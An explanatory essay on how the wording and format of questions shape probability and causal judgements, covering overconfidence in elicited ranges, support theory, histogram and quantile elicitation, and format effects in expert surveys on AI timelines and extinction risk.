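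A small bias remains even in evaluation, because the country in question can never be among the remembered cases. In a simulation with the populations of 188 countries, this bias made evaluations only slightly overconfident, while ranges stretching from the smallest to the largest of three remembered populations contained the true value only about half the time.

Hansson and colleagues then tested the prediction on 40 students. Twenty each produced 120 ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. The other twenty each saw one producer's ranges and judged how likely each range was to contain the true figure. The judges were significantly less overconfident than the producers. When the judges later produced their own ranges for the same countries, they became as overconfident as the first group, so the difference was not due to who was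 in which group.

But the judges' stated probabilities were still about ten percentage points too high, whereas the simulation had predicted an error close to zero. The two groups may have remembered many of the same countries. If everyone thinks of China, India and Japan, a judge's examples are not independent of the ones that shaped the range. If both people remember exactly the same countries, the model predicts no difference between the formats. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because nobody observed which countries the students had in mind.

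### Objections to the sampling account

People often describe distributions that are at least as wide as the real ones, although these should usually be narrower if people rely on a few remembered cases. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier study by Moore, Carter and Yang, in which people predicted where balls would land in a Galton board, a device where balls bounce down through rows of pegs into bins. The predictions were more spread out than the actual results, yet people's confidence ranges were still too narrow.

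These findings are compatible because a forecaster has two reasons to be unsure. Commuting times in Philadelphia vary from person to person, and most people also don't know the average. A well-calibrated estimate of a random Philadelphian's commute has to allow for both, so it should be wider than the true distribution of commuting times. In three experiments on everyday quantities, Soll and colleagues found that people's distributions were about as concentrated as the real ones, which left no allowance for their own ignorance. People knew that they lacked knowledge but didn't know how to show it in their answers. Naive sampling can explain the missing allowance, but it has more trouble explaining why people's distributions weren't narrower than the real ones.

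The theory also fits some questions better than others. Most people asked when Mozart was born would probably think about what they know about him, rather than treat him as a random draw from a group of classical composers. Yet the ranges people give for such facts are also too narrow.

Teigen and Jørgensen found that the width of people's ranges barely changed with the requested confidence. This is another difficulty for the idea that people read limits off a set of remembered cases, because they should then give a wider range for 90% than for 50%. Hansson's students did give wider ranges for higher confidence, but each of them produced ranges at all three levels, which may have reminded them that the width was supposed to change.

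A rival account holds that people keep ranges narrow to be informative. A builder who says that a job will take "between two days and three years" is almost sure to be right, but has told the customer very little. In the discussion of *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, one contributor defends this account by pointing out that most of the experiments did not reward people in a way that made an honest range their best answer. The account would explain why people have so little confidence in their own 90% ranges. Naive sampling can also explain this if people think of new examples when they look back at a range, because on average only 60% of the new examples would fall within the span of the original four.

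### Changing who chooses the confidence

The most direct remedy is to give people a range and ask how likely it is to contain the true value, instead of asking them to produce a range themselves. In two experiments reported in *Subjective probability intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin found that overconfidence almost disappeared with this format. It helps only if the questioner has a sensible range to offer, and offering one may give respondents a hint about the answer. Winman, Hansson and Juslin also reduced overconfidence with an adaptive method, which adjusts the range until the respondent gives it the desired probability.

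Several procedures for consulting experts use the four-step question, which asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The expert chooses both the range and the confidence level, and doesn't have to work out what a 90% range would look like. Teigen and Jørgensen's results give some reason to expect this to help, since they found less overconfidence when people chose a range without an assigned confidence level than when they had to give a 90% range.

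Experts will choose different confidence levels, so a researcher has to rescale their ranges to compare them. If an expert is 60% sure of a range and the researcher needs a 90% range, stretching it in proportion makes it 1.5 times as wide. But if the expert's beliefs follow a bell curve, the 90% range should be nearly twice as wide as the original. The researcher can't tell from the four answers which assumption is right.

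The order of the questions seems to matter little. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, some participants gave their best guess before the two limits and the confidence rating, and others gave it afterwards. The order had no significant overall effect on accuracy in eight of nine tests, and no effect on the calibration of the ranges. But everyone in this experiment rated their own confidence, so it could not test whether that is better than aiming for a fixed 90%.

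Researchers could also correct ranges after collecting them, for instance by doubling every width. Soll and Klayman's data suggest that this would be unreliable, because some ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be, and overconfidence differed considerably between subjects and between men and women. In a reply printed in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jonathan Baron doubted that any mathematical correction would work consistently but thought that some psychological ones might help a lot, though he said he didn't know the literature very well.

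Combining several people's ranges is more promising. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, applied four simple rules for combining ranges to data from earlier experiments, including Soll and Klayman's. They found that the combined ranges could be less overconfident than individual ones. This makes sense if each person relies on a few examples, because a group will remember more of them.

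### Splitting a category

Many surveys avoid ranges by listing the possible outcomes and asking for a probability for each. The answers then depend on how the researcher divides the list. In one experiment, some participants put the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%, while others judged the parts of that category separately.

| Cause of death | Judged probability |
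|---|---|
| Cancer | 18% |
| Heart attack | 22% |
| Other natural causes | 33% |
| Total of the three | 73% |
| Natural causes, judged as a whole | 58% |

Psychologists call this pattern subadditivity, meaning that people give the whole a lower probability than its parts add up to. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained it in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

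s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where *s* is the support. A description that names the parts of a category usually has more support than one that names only the category, because it reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid.

Suppose a machine has three possible faults, and each has a support of 10 when someone names it. Any two of them have a support of only 15, instead of 20, when they are lumped together as "some other fault". Someone judging a named fault against "some other fault" will give it a probability of 10/(10 + 15), or 40%. The same is true of each fault, so the three probabilities add up to 120%.

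Noise could produce a similar pattern. In Costello and Watts's model of misread memories, splitting an event into three parts adds 2*d* to the total, where *d* is the error rate, so a rate of 7.5% would account for the whole 15-point gap in the causes of death. But that rate is calculated from the gap itself, so it can't show that noise was the cause. A better test would compare different ways of splitting the same event into three. The noise model predicts the same increase for all of them, while support theory predicts a larger increase when the named parts are ones people would otherwise have forgotten.

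When all the options appear together and the answers must add up to 100%, another influence comes in. People tend to start from an equal share for each option and adjust too little. Fox and Clemen (2005) called the result partition dependence, because the probabilities depend on how the question partitions the possibilities, and described it as a "bias toward the ignorance prior", meaning the equal shares that someone with no information might choose. A simple model of the answer for one of *n* options is

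(1 − w) × belief + w × 1/n,

where *w* is the weight on equal shares.

Suppose a manager believes there is a 20% chance that a project will finish later than next year, and that *w* is 0.3. If the options are "this year", "next year" and "later", she will give "later" 24%. If the form splits "later" into four separate periods, her total for them will be 34%. The total rises even though she has learned nothing new about the project and didn't need reminding that later years exist. Partition dependence therefore differs from the forgetting that support theory describes, although both raise the total for a category that the researcher has split.

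### Drawing the whole distribution

Histogram methods also use lists of outcomes, with each option covering part of a numerical scale. The New York Federal Reserve, for example, regularly asks consumers how likely inflation is to fall between 2% and 4%, and within other intervals. Haran developed a version called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), in which respondents see the full range of possible values divided into intervals and give a probability for each. A researcher can then find a 90% range by adding up the probabilities of neighbouring intervals, without asking respondents for the range directly. Haran found that this reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it.

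In an online experiment with 619 people, participants predicted a distribution much more accurately by drawing it than by stating figures about it. Everyone was shown 100 numbers from 1 to 10 in a minute and then predicted a second draw from the same bag. Some placed 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Others estimated quantiles, the values below which given shares of the distribution lie, by giving the value of, for instance, the 11th or 90th lowest ball. Others gave limits they were 90% certain of, or an average. On average, the 80% ranges taken from the columns covered about 82% of the true distribution. The ranges from the stated quantiles covered 48%, and even the best method using stated figures reached only 65%, after the researchers had discarded incoherent answers.

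The researchers used six sets of numbers but showed each set to people answering in every format, so those who gave narrow ranges had as much information as the others. They may have recalled a few numbers near the middle, while those who had to place a hundred balls kept searching their memories for more extreme ones. However, the task was unusually easy in one respect, because participants had just seen the distribution they were describing. When Soll and colleagues used SPIES to ask people about quantities they knew imperfectly, such as house prices and temperatures, they were still overconfident.

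Drawing a distribution can also weaken anchoring. In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) asked 732 Americans about the price of a night in a four-star hotel in Rome. Most first said whether the average price was above or below an anchor, which was $134 for some and $546 for others. Participants then either estimated the average or drew a histogram with 16 bars, each covering $50.

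| Format | Mean estimate after $134 | Mean estimate after $546 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated directly | $292 | $481 | $189 |
| Average taken from the histogram | $339 | $418 | $80 |

The effect of the anchor was 58% smaller with the histogram. Holm and colleagues had expected this, partly because a single number resembles an average more than it resembles a whole distribution. Partition dependence could also have contributed. Sixteen equal bars from $0 to $799 would have an average of about $400, so a drift towards equal shares would raise the low group's average and lower the high group's, as happened here. The anchors were irrelevant, but they also made people seem more certain by narrowing their histograms, which had average standard deviations of $141 and $134, compared with $151 for people who saw no anchor.

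The same drift toward equal shares may explain some of the improvement in calibration from SPIES. Imagine a respondent who is 90% sure that the answer lies in the middle two of ten intervals. If his answer gives a weight of 0.8 to this belief and 0.2 to equal shares, he assigns those two intervals a total of only 76%. If the researcher had instead divided the same middle region into eight intervals and left one on each side, the respondent would have assigned it 88%. Drawing many intervals where respondents think the answer is unlikely to be can therefore make them seem more cautious, even if they haven't thought harder about what they don't know.

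### Quantiles or probabilities

Forecasting tournaments have usually given forecasters a set of intervals and asked for the probability of each, but they can instead fix the probabilities and ask for quantiles. If the question is about the rouble's exchange rate against the dollar, a forecaster might divide 100% among ranges such as "less than 80" and "80 to 85". Alternatively, she might name the rates that she thinks the outcome has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. Surveys about when an event will happen can likewise ask how probable it is by given years (fixed-years questions) or by which year it reaches given probabilities (fixed-probabilities questions).

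In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared the two formats using forecasts that 1,147 people made in five surveys, to find out which format was better at identifying good forecasters.

| Measure | Probability questions | Quantile questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among six questions in a set (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is the maximum) | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
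| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Share of the variation in accuracy in those two surveys that accuracy in the other three could predict | 17% | 66% |

Quantile questions were clearly more reliable in this sense, although some people answered them incoherently. A few entered the values in reverse order. Others entered values that rose and then fell, so the rate they gave as having a 95% chance of not being exceeded was lower than the one they gave for 50%.

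These results are compatible with the evidence against produced ranges, even though someone who gives the 5% and 95% quantiles has produced a 90% range, because reliability and calibration are different properties. If everyone's ranges are half as wide as they should be, the people with the best central estimates can still come out ahead on every set of questions. The advantage of quantiles may also come partly from the scoring. The study used a different scoring rule for each format, and in simulations the scores for probability questions bunched together when the outcome was close to what people expected, which made good and poor forecasters hard to tell apart. Tournament organizers looking for talented forecasters have good reason to ask for quantiles, but they would need to check separately how often the truth falls between them before using them as 90% ranges.

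## How surveys ask experts about AI timelines and extinction risk

AI researchers have answered both fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The organisers invite people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 of them in the third round, held in autumn 2023.

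Grace and colleagues expected the wording of the questions to affect the answers, so they gave different versions to random subsets of respondents. Half the respondents got the fixed-years format for every question about when AI would reach a milestone, and the other half got the fixed-probabilities format for all of them.

### Years or probabilities

The survey's best-known question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AI Impacts, one group in the 2023 version estimated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching this point to be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other group estimated the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years.

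On the first form, which asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years, or about 2043. On the second, which asked for the probability within a given number of years, the median reached 50% only at 40 years, or about 2063. The groups were random halves of the same population, so their typical answers should have matched. A researcher who thinks there is an even chance within 20 years should write "20 years" beside 50% on the first form and "50%" beside 20 years on the second.

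Grace and colleagues found the same two-to-one ratio when they fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% after 17 years (about 2040) in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years (about 2057) in the fixed-years group. They got the widely quoted date of 2047 by giving the two formats equal weight, so it falls between the two groups' dates.

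The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the change that drew most attention to the survey, a 13-year fall in the combined date from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. The fall could still be real, because both rounds used the same two formats and a constant bias would cancel out when they are compared. Even the format that gave later dates produced a forecast of 34 years, shorter than the previous year's combined forecast of 37 years.

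Grace and colleagues say that the fixed-years format also produced systematically later dates before 2023, in the first round and in 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which presents the first round, reports a combined forecast of 45 years from 352 researchers.

The fourth round went out in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the results, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had moved earlier again, to 2042. The article gives one date for all respondents, so it remains unclear whether the two question formats still produced different answers, as they had in the first three rounds.

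Some general explanations for format effects don't fit this one. The noise that Costello and Watts describe doesn't change a probability of 50%, so it would flatten a researcher's curve without moving the year in which the curve reaches 50%. Partition dependence doesn't explain the effect either. If respondents gave equal probability to each of the four periods on the form (up to 10 years, 10 to 20, 20 to 40, and later), their 50% point would be at 20 years, the same as the other group's.

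A more promising explanation is that asking for a year implies that the event will happen. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never do every task. If the survey gives him years and asks for probabilities, he can express this by never going above 70%. If it asks for the year when the probability reaches 90%, no year is correct, and he may decide that the question means "if it happens, when?" His answer for 50% will then be too early, because it will be the year when the overall probability is only 35%, half of his 70%. Other habits could widen the gap between the two forms. Someone asked for a number of years may start from the present and adjust too little, while someone asked about a definite date may be reluctant to give a high probability.

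Nobody yet knows which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this, and they give the formats equal weight because they have no reason to prefer one. Quantile questions are more reliable, but that doesn't show that they are more accurate, because the best and worst forecasters could all be twenty years too early.

The survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch, and these can eventually be used to test which format is more accurate. Researchers expected most of the tasks to become feasible within ten years, and each task drew around 250 estimates, split between the formats. But the 39 outcomes are not independent. If AI progresses faster than researchers expected, many tasks will become feasible early, and the format that produces earlier dates will score better on nearly all of them, even if only because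 its bias happened to be in the right direction. If progress is slower than expected, the results will be misleading in the same way, but in favour of the other format.

### All tasks or all occupations

Another change in wording has an even larger effect. Some respondents in each round estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and concern feasibility rather than adoption. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the occupations question in the 2016 survey as "worded to be logically equivalent" to the question about tasks.

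| Survey round | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In all four rounds, researchers put full automation of labour at least half a century after machines that can do every task. It should come first or at the same time, because every occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every job. People also do many tasks that belong to no occupation, and full automation of labour wouldn't require machines to do those.

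Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. They call it a framing effect only "insofar as" the two terms refer to the same thing, and they note that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. Even if being a surgeon involves more than completing surgical tasks, perhaps because responsibility for the patient can't be divided up, the definition is about machines carrying out the occupation better than human workers. It is hard to see what part of the occupation a machine couldn't do if it already outperformed people at every task.

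The questions also differed in more than their definitions. Only the one about tasks included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", such as, presumably, a world war. A researcher might think there is an 80% chance of machines doing every task by 2116 if science continues undisturbed, but a 37.5% chance of a disruption that would rule this out for the whole period. Her overall probability would then be 50%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, she could sincerely answer 2116 without the assumption and a much earlier year with it. Respondents would have to be very pessimistic about disruption for this to explain the whole gap, though, and even more pessimistic if a disruption would only delay progress for a decade or two.

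The questions respondents answered just beforehand seem a likelier cause. Those who got the occupations question first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to go. The date by which *all* occupations are automatable depends on the last one, so this made respondents think about the cases that would hold up full automation. (The largest group of answers, 91 of them, fell under "Computer and Mathematical" occupations, which presumably includes the respondents' own.) Nobody asked the tasks group to name the hardest task. Researchers could easily test this explanation by asking half of a future tasks group to do so before giving a date.

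Grace and colleagues mention two more possible explanations, based on testing the questions. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may answer the occupations question as though it were about employers adopting the machines, despite the instruction. If so, the later date is partly a forecast of robotics or the labour market, and it would be misleading to read it as a forecast of AI capability.

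### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave only three points, so a published date such as 2047 depends on how researchers turn thousands of these triples into one curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) separates this into two steps. The analyst first fits a continuous probability distribution to each person's three points, then combines the distributions, and both steps require judgement.

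For the first step, Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise to 100%. Two numbers determine each curve, so it generally can't pass through three points. If a gamma curve gives 10% at 10 years and 50% at 20 years, it has to reach 90% at about 35 years. If a researcher gave those first two answers but put 90% at 100 years, the fitted curve would miss at least one of his answers. The gamma distribution also assumes that the event will happen eventually, which some respondents may not believe. Adamczewski prefers more flexible curves, which can stay closer to the answers.

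The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. Half of the respondents got the fixed-years form, which usually stopped at 50 years. The occupations date of 2116 is more than four decades past that point, so for these respondents it relies on extrapolating the curve. This may be one reason the gap between tasks and occupations is much smaller near the start of the curves, where the 10% dates were 2027 and 2037.

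In the second step, Grace and colleagues took the mean of the individual curves, while Adamczewski took the median. Suppose five researchers give these chances of reaching a milestone by an early date and by a late one.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the early date | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 95% | 25% | 10% |
| By the late date | 5% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 75% | 90% |

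One enthusiast raises the mean at the early date, and one sceptic lowers it at the late date. So a mean curve tends to be flatter than a typical respondent's, with an earlier 10% date and a later 90% date. The survey's 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 would result whether every researcher gave it 10% or one in ten was certain of it and the rest thought it impossible.

The median better describes the typical expert, but the mean reflects the fact that some experts are very confident, which matters to a government preparing for an early arrival. Minor changes to the code and data cleaning also moved the 2022 survey's date for all tasks from 2059, which AI Impacts first reported, to 2060.

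Adamczewski also recommends reporting a single headline result that combines the tasks and occupations questions. His combined median is 2073, compared with 2047 for tasks, the date most newspaper readers will have seen, and 2116 for occupations. Combining the questions is reasonable if they are two noisy ways of asking about one event, because reporting only one would hide how much the wording matters. If they describe different events, 2073 doesn't answer either question. Even if they describe the same event, nobody has shown that the true date lies between the two medians, or between the dates from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats.

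### How the extinction questions differ

The 2023 survey asked about extinction in several ways. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists four such questions, three with a median answer of 5% and one with a median answer of 10%.

| What the question asked about | Median |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% |
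| The same outcome as in the first question, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, such as extinction | 5% |

Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all of the ways together. Yet respondents' median estimate for it was twice as high. A plausible explanation from support theory is that the question about losing control gives respondents a specific story about how the disaster happens, while the general question leaves them to think of one. Adding a limit of 100 years to the general question didn't lower the median either, although it excludes every later catastrophe. Perhaps most respondents were already thinking of roughly the next century, or perhaps 5% is just the number that people write for a serious but unlikely danger.

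But the doubling overstates how much the answers differed. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues write that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, "depending on how we asked". People favour round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%. The median can therefore jump from 5% to at least 10% when the share of respondents who say 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half. A shift of at most 14 percentage points in that share was enough to double the median.

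Respondents' use of round numbers also affects comparisons over time. Portfolio reports that the median for the general question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the 2024 survey, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Researchers may have become somewhat more worried, but it would be misleading to say that experts' estimate of extinction risk doubled in a year. Across the three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Those shares are more informative than the median because they don't depend on which round number the middle respondent picked.

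All of these medians also include outcomes short of extinction. A researcher who expects humanity to survive indefinitely under machine control should count that as disempowerment. So answers to the general question can't be used as a probability of extinction to compare with the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, even before accounting for the scale, which changed the graduates' answers by a factor of 750,000.

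Reusing a question in another survey introduces further differences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how the organisers of an event at Harvard University adapted the general question by adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets and replacing the blank space with a list of ranges. Before the event, the audience's mean was 50.5% and its median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with the researchers' median of 5%. Most of that gap probably comes from who chose to attend, but two years of AI progress had also passed. Because the audience, wording and date all changed along with the format, nobody can say how much the new format contributed.

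### Forecasting what a panel will say

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses monthly surveys to track what computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the general public believe about AI. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks.

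A reader objected that even the slowest scenario assumed a great deal of progress. Respondents who expected AI to change little by 2030 had to choose the scenario closest to their view, though none fitted it. The list might also have influenced respondents with less settled opinions, who could reasonably assume that the three scenarios covered the range informed people consider realistic and that "moderate" was the sensible middle. The panel's researchers replied that the reader had identified many of the question's shortcomings, accepted that framing effects matter, and welcomed suggestions for better questions. Giving a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with almost no progress would show how much the framing affects answers to this question.

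The second complaint was that the researchers had misdescribed the answers. Respondents had estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. Such an estimate is a metaprediction, a forecast of what other people will say. The researchers had announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, although respondents had not given a probability for any scenario.

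A share of votes is a different quantity from a chance. If an expert thinks there is a probability *p* that rapid progress really will be the best match, the share of panelists she should expect to choose it is

pa + (1 − p)b,

where *a* is the share who would choose "rapid" if it were the best match, and *b* is the share who would choose it even if it weren't. The same forecast of 23% is compatible with very different beliefs.

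| Share choosing "rapid" if it is the best match (*a*) | Share choosing it if it is not (*b*) | Value of *p* when the forecast is 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 46% |

The forecast share has to equal the probability only in the first row, where every panelist recognises the right answer. An expert might be certain that progress won't be rapid and still answer 23%, because she thinks about a quarter of her colleagues would call it rapid whatever happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of its experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard maths questions, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Panelists who disagree this sharply about the future may also disagree about which scenario has come true.

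A scenario can also be the "best match" without everything in its description happening. In 2030, a panelist could choose "rapid" because AI had gone well past the moderate scenario, even if it had never written a prize-worthy novel. So even if 23% were a real probability that "rapid" would be the best match, it would not be the probability that the events in its description would happen.

The researchers at first defended their wording, as long as it included the qualification about the best match. Nobody can measure objectively whether progress was "moderate", but a panel vote at least gives researchers an outcome to score forecasts against. They could then reward accuracy, as in reciprocal scoring, where forecasters earn more for predicting other people's forecasts well. They also argued that a crowd's collective judgement tends to be good. These are fair reasons to ask the question, but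 they don't justify relabelling the answers, because experts rewarded for predicting the vote have a reason to report how they expect the panel to vote, including any mistakes they expect their colleagues to make.

In December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording is quoted in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's announcement. A small change to the question, asking how likely it is that more than half of the panel will choose "rapid", would have produced a real probability and kept the incentive. An expert who expects about 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happens should give an answer close to zero.

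## How data displays and question wording change causal judgements

A question about cause and effect can have several right answers, depending on exactly what is being asked. Suppose 40 people have a headache and half of them take a medicine.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | 16 (cell A) | 4 (cell B) |
| Did not take it | 12 (cell C) | 8 (cell D) |

Psychologists often summarise a two-by-two table like this by its contingency, which is how much more often the effect occurs with the candidate cause than without it. The symbol for contingency is ΔP:

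ΔP = A/(A + B) − C/(C + D).

Here ΔP is 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2.

In 1997 the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed another measure, causal power. If 60% of people recover without the medicine, it can only make a difference to the other 40%. It raised the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, so it cured half of the people it could have helped:

power = ΔP / (1 − the effect's rate without the cause)

= 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

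This calculation assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike and that the medicine works independently of whatever else cures headaches. Power has the advantage that it can carry over to new groups. For example, among patients who never recover unaided, the medicine should cure about 50%, whereas ΔP would suggest 20%.

Someone asked to rate the medicine's effectiveness from 0 to 100 could therefore defend either 20 or 50, whereas more specific questions have more definite answers.

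| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many percentage points does the medicine add to the recovery rate? | 20 |
| What share of the patients who wouldn't recover without it does it cure? | 50% |
| How likely is a patient who takes it to recover? | 80% |
| If a patient took it and recovered, how likely is it that he wouldn't have recovered without it? | 25% |

The last answer comes from comparing the 16 recoveries among people who took the medicine with the 12 expected without it. Two people who answer 25 and 80 may agree completely about what the medicine does.

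When ΔP is zero, power is zero too, unless everyone recovers without the medicine, in which case power is undefined. Many experiments use such data because a rating of effectiveness should then be zero on either measure. People who still conclude that the cause works have a causal illusion. According to *Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes*, the illusion is especially strong when the cause or the effect is common, since the two then often occur together by chance.

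### Cases, tables and time lines

In 1965 Ward and Jenkins compared people who saw the cases one at a time, in a summary table, or both ways. People who got the data in a table were more likely to use ΔP, according to *Presentation format influences the strength of causal illusions* (Barreiro, Del Carpio and colleagues, 2025). Arkes and Harkness later found that people who saw one case at a time relied most often on cell A alone, the number of times the cause and the effect occurred together. Those who saw a table most often compared A + D, the cases that fit a causal link, with B + C, the cases that don't.

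Comparing the diagonals uses all the data but can still mislead. If the four cells contain 18, 6, 6 and 2 patients, the diagonals add up to 18 + 2 = 20 and 6 + 6 = 12, which looks like good evidence for the medicine. But 75% of the patients in each group recovered, so ΔP is zero.

With a summary table, people don't have to remember the cases, but they also don't decide for themselves what counts as a case. In one series of experiments, college students judged whether tapping a wire caused a radio to buzz or prevented it from buzzing. Some saw a summary table, and others saw the taps and buzzes on an unbroken or segmented time line. In every format, ratings rose with ΔP and with how often the radio buzzed overall, but the overall rate had less influence with the table.

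Students who saw the unbroken line also gave less extreme ratings when tapping decreased the rate of buzzes than when it increased the rate by the same amount. This difference shrank when the line was broken or when students were encouraged to divide it themselves, and it mostly disappeared with the table.

An observer can validly divide an unbroken timeline into intervals of different lengths, and the choice changes how many times "nothing happened". Suppose someone taps ten times in a minute, and the radio buzzes straight after five of the taps and five times at other moments. With 60 one-second intervals, there is a buzz in 5 of the 10 intervals with a tap and 5 of the 50 without one, so ΔP, the difference between these proportions, is 0.4. With 30 two-second intervals, there is a buzz in 5 of the 10 intervals with a tap and 5 of the 20 without one, so ΔP is 0.25.

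### Trees, icons and bars

A frequency tree starts with the total number of patients, splits it into those who took the medicine and those who did not, and then splits each group by whether they recovered. It shows the same kind of nested counts that make diagnostic problems easier. *The impact of presentation format on causal inferences* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Payton and Murphy, 2008) compared trees with written descriptions and with tables that used icons. Participants solved six problems, three with a ΔP of zero and three with a ΔP of 0.5. According to Barreiro and colleagues, people who saw trees were better at telling the two kinds apart.

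The icons helped only when the effect followed the cause 75% of the time. When it followed 50% of the time, people couldn't distinguish a ΔP of 0.5 from a ΔP of zero. They gave similar ratings to a cause whose effect never occurred without it and to one whose effect was just as common without it. Anyone who looked only at the cases with the cause would have seen no difference, because the effect occurred in half of them either way.

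Barreiro and colleagues randomly assigned 256 people in Spain to see one of four displays of a fictitious trial. The trial had the same patient numbers as the example above (18, 6, 6 and 2), which the researchers chose because frequent causes and effects should produce a strong illusion. Participants then rated how effective the substance was against headaches, from 0 to 100.

| Display | Mean rating of a substance with no effect |
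|---|---|
| One patient at a time | 59.0 |
| Table of numbers | 54.2 |
| Table of icons | 44.6 |
| Frequency tree | 40.1 |

Ratings were significantly lower with icons and trees than when patients were shown one at a time. The table of numbers gave no significant benefit, contrary to the earlier research. The experiment used only one set of numbers, so the disagreement may be due to the particular problem rather than the display. The averages also combine two groups, people who recognised that there was no link and people who still thought the substance worked quite well. This split was most visible with icons and trees.

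The tree's advantage might have come from showing how many patients are in each group, which people need to know to compare recovery rates. Barreiro and colleagues tested this idea on another 390 people by adding the totals to a table of numbers, or by colouring the two groups differently. Neither change helped, with average ratings of 50.6 for the plain table, 48.5 with totals and 53.3 with colours.

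How people used the numbers mattered far more. After giving their ratings, they explained their reasoning. Those who had considered only the patients who took the substance gave an average rating of 72. Those who compared the groups without working out proportions averaged 66, and those who compared the proportion of each group that recovered averaged 24.

In a third experiment, with 251 people in the UK, the average rating was 35.9 for people who saw a tree and 50.2 for those who saw a table of numbers. People who saw the tree were also more likely to compare proportions. When the analysis accounted for people's strategies, the display had no significant effect on ratings, which is consistent with trees working mainly by prompting a better strategy. But participants described their reasoning after giving their ratings, so some may have been justifying their answers.

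Stacked bars can also make proportions easier to see. *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* (Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2020) reports an experiment in which 127 people judged three fertilisers that were supposed to make a plant bloom. For each fertiliser, 80% of unfertilised plants bloomed, compared with 70% of fertilised plants, so ΔP was −0.1. The problems differed only in how many plants had received the fertiliser. In the hard problem, so many had received it that most of the blooming plants were fertilised, which made the fertiliser look helpful.

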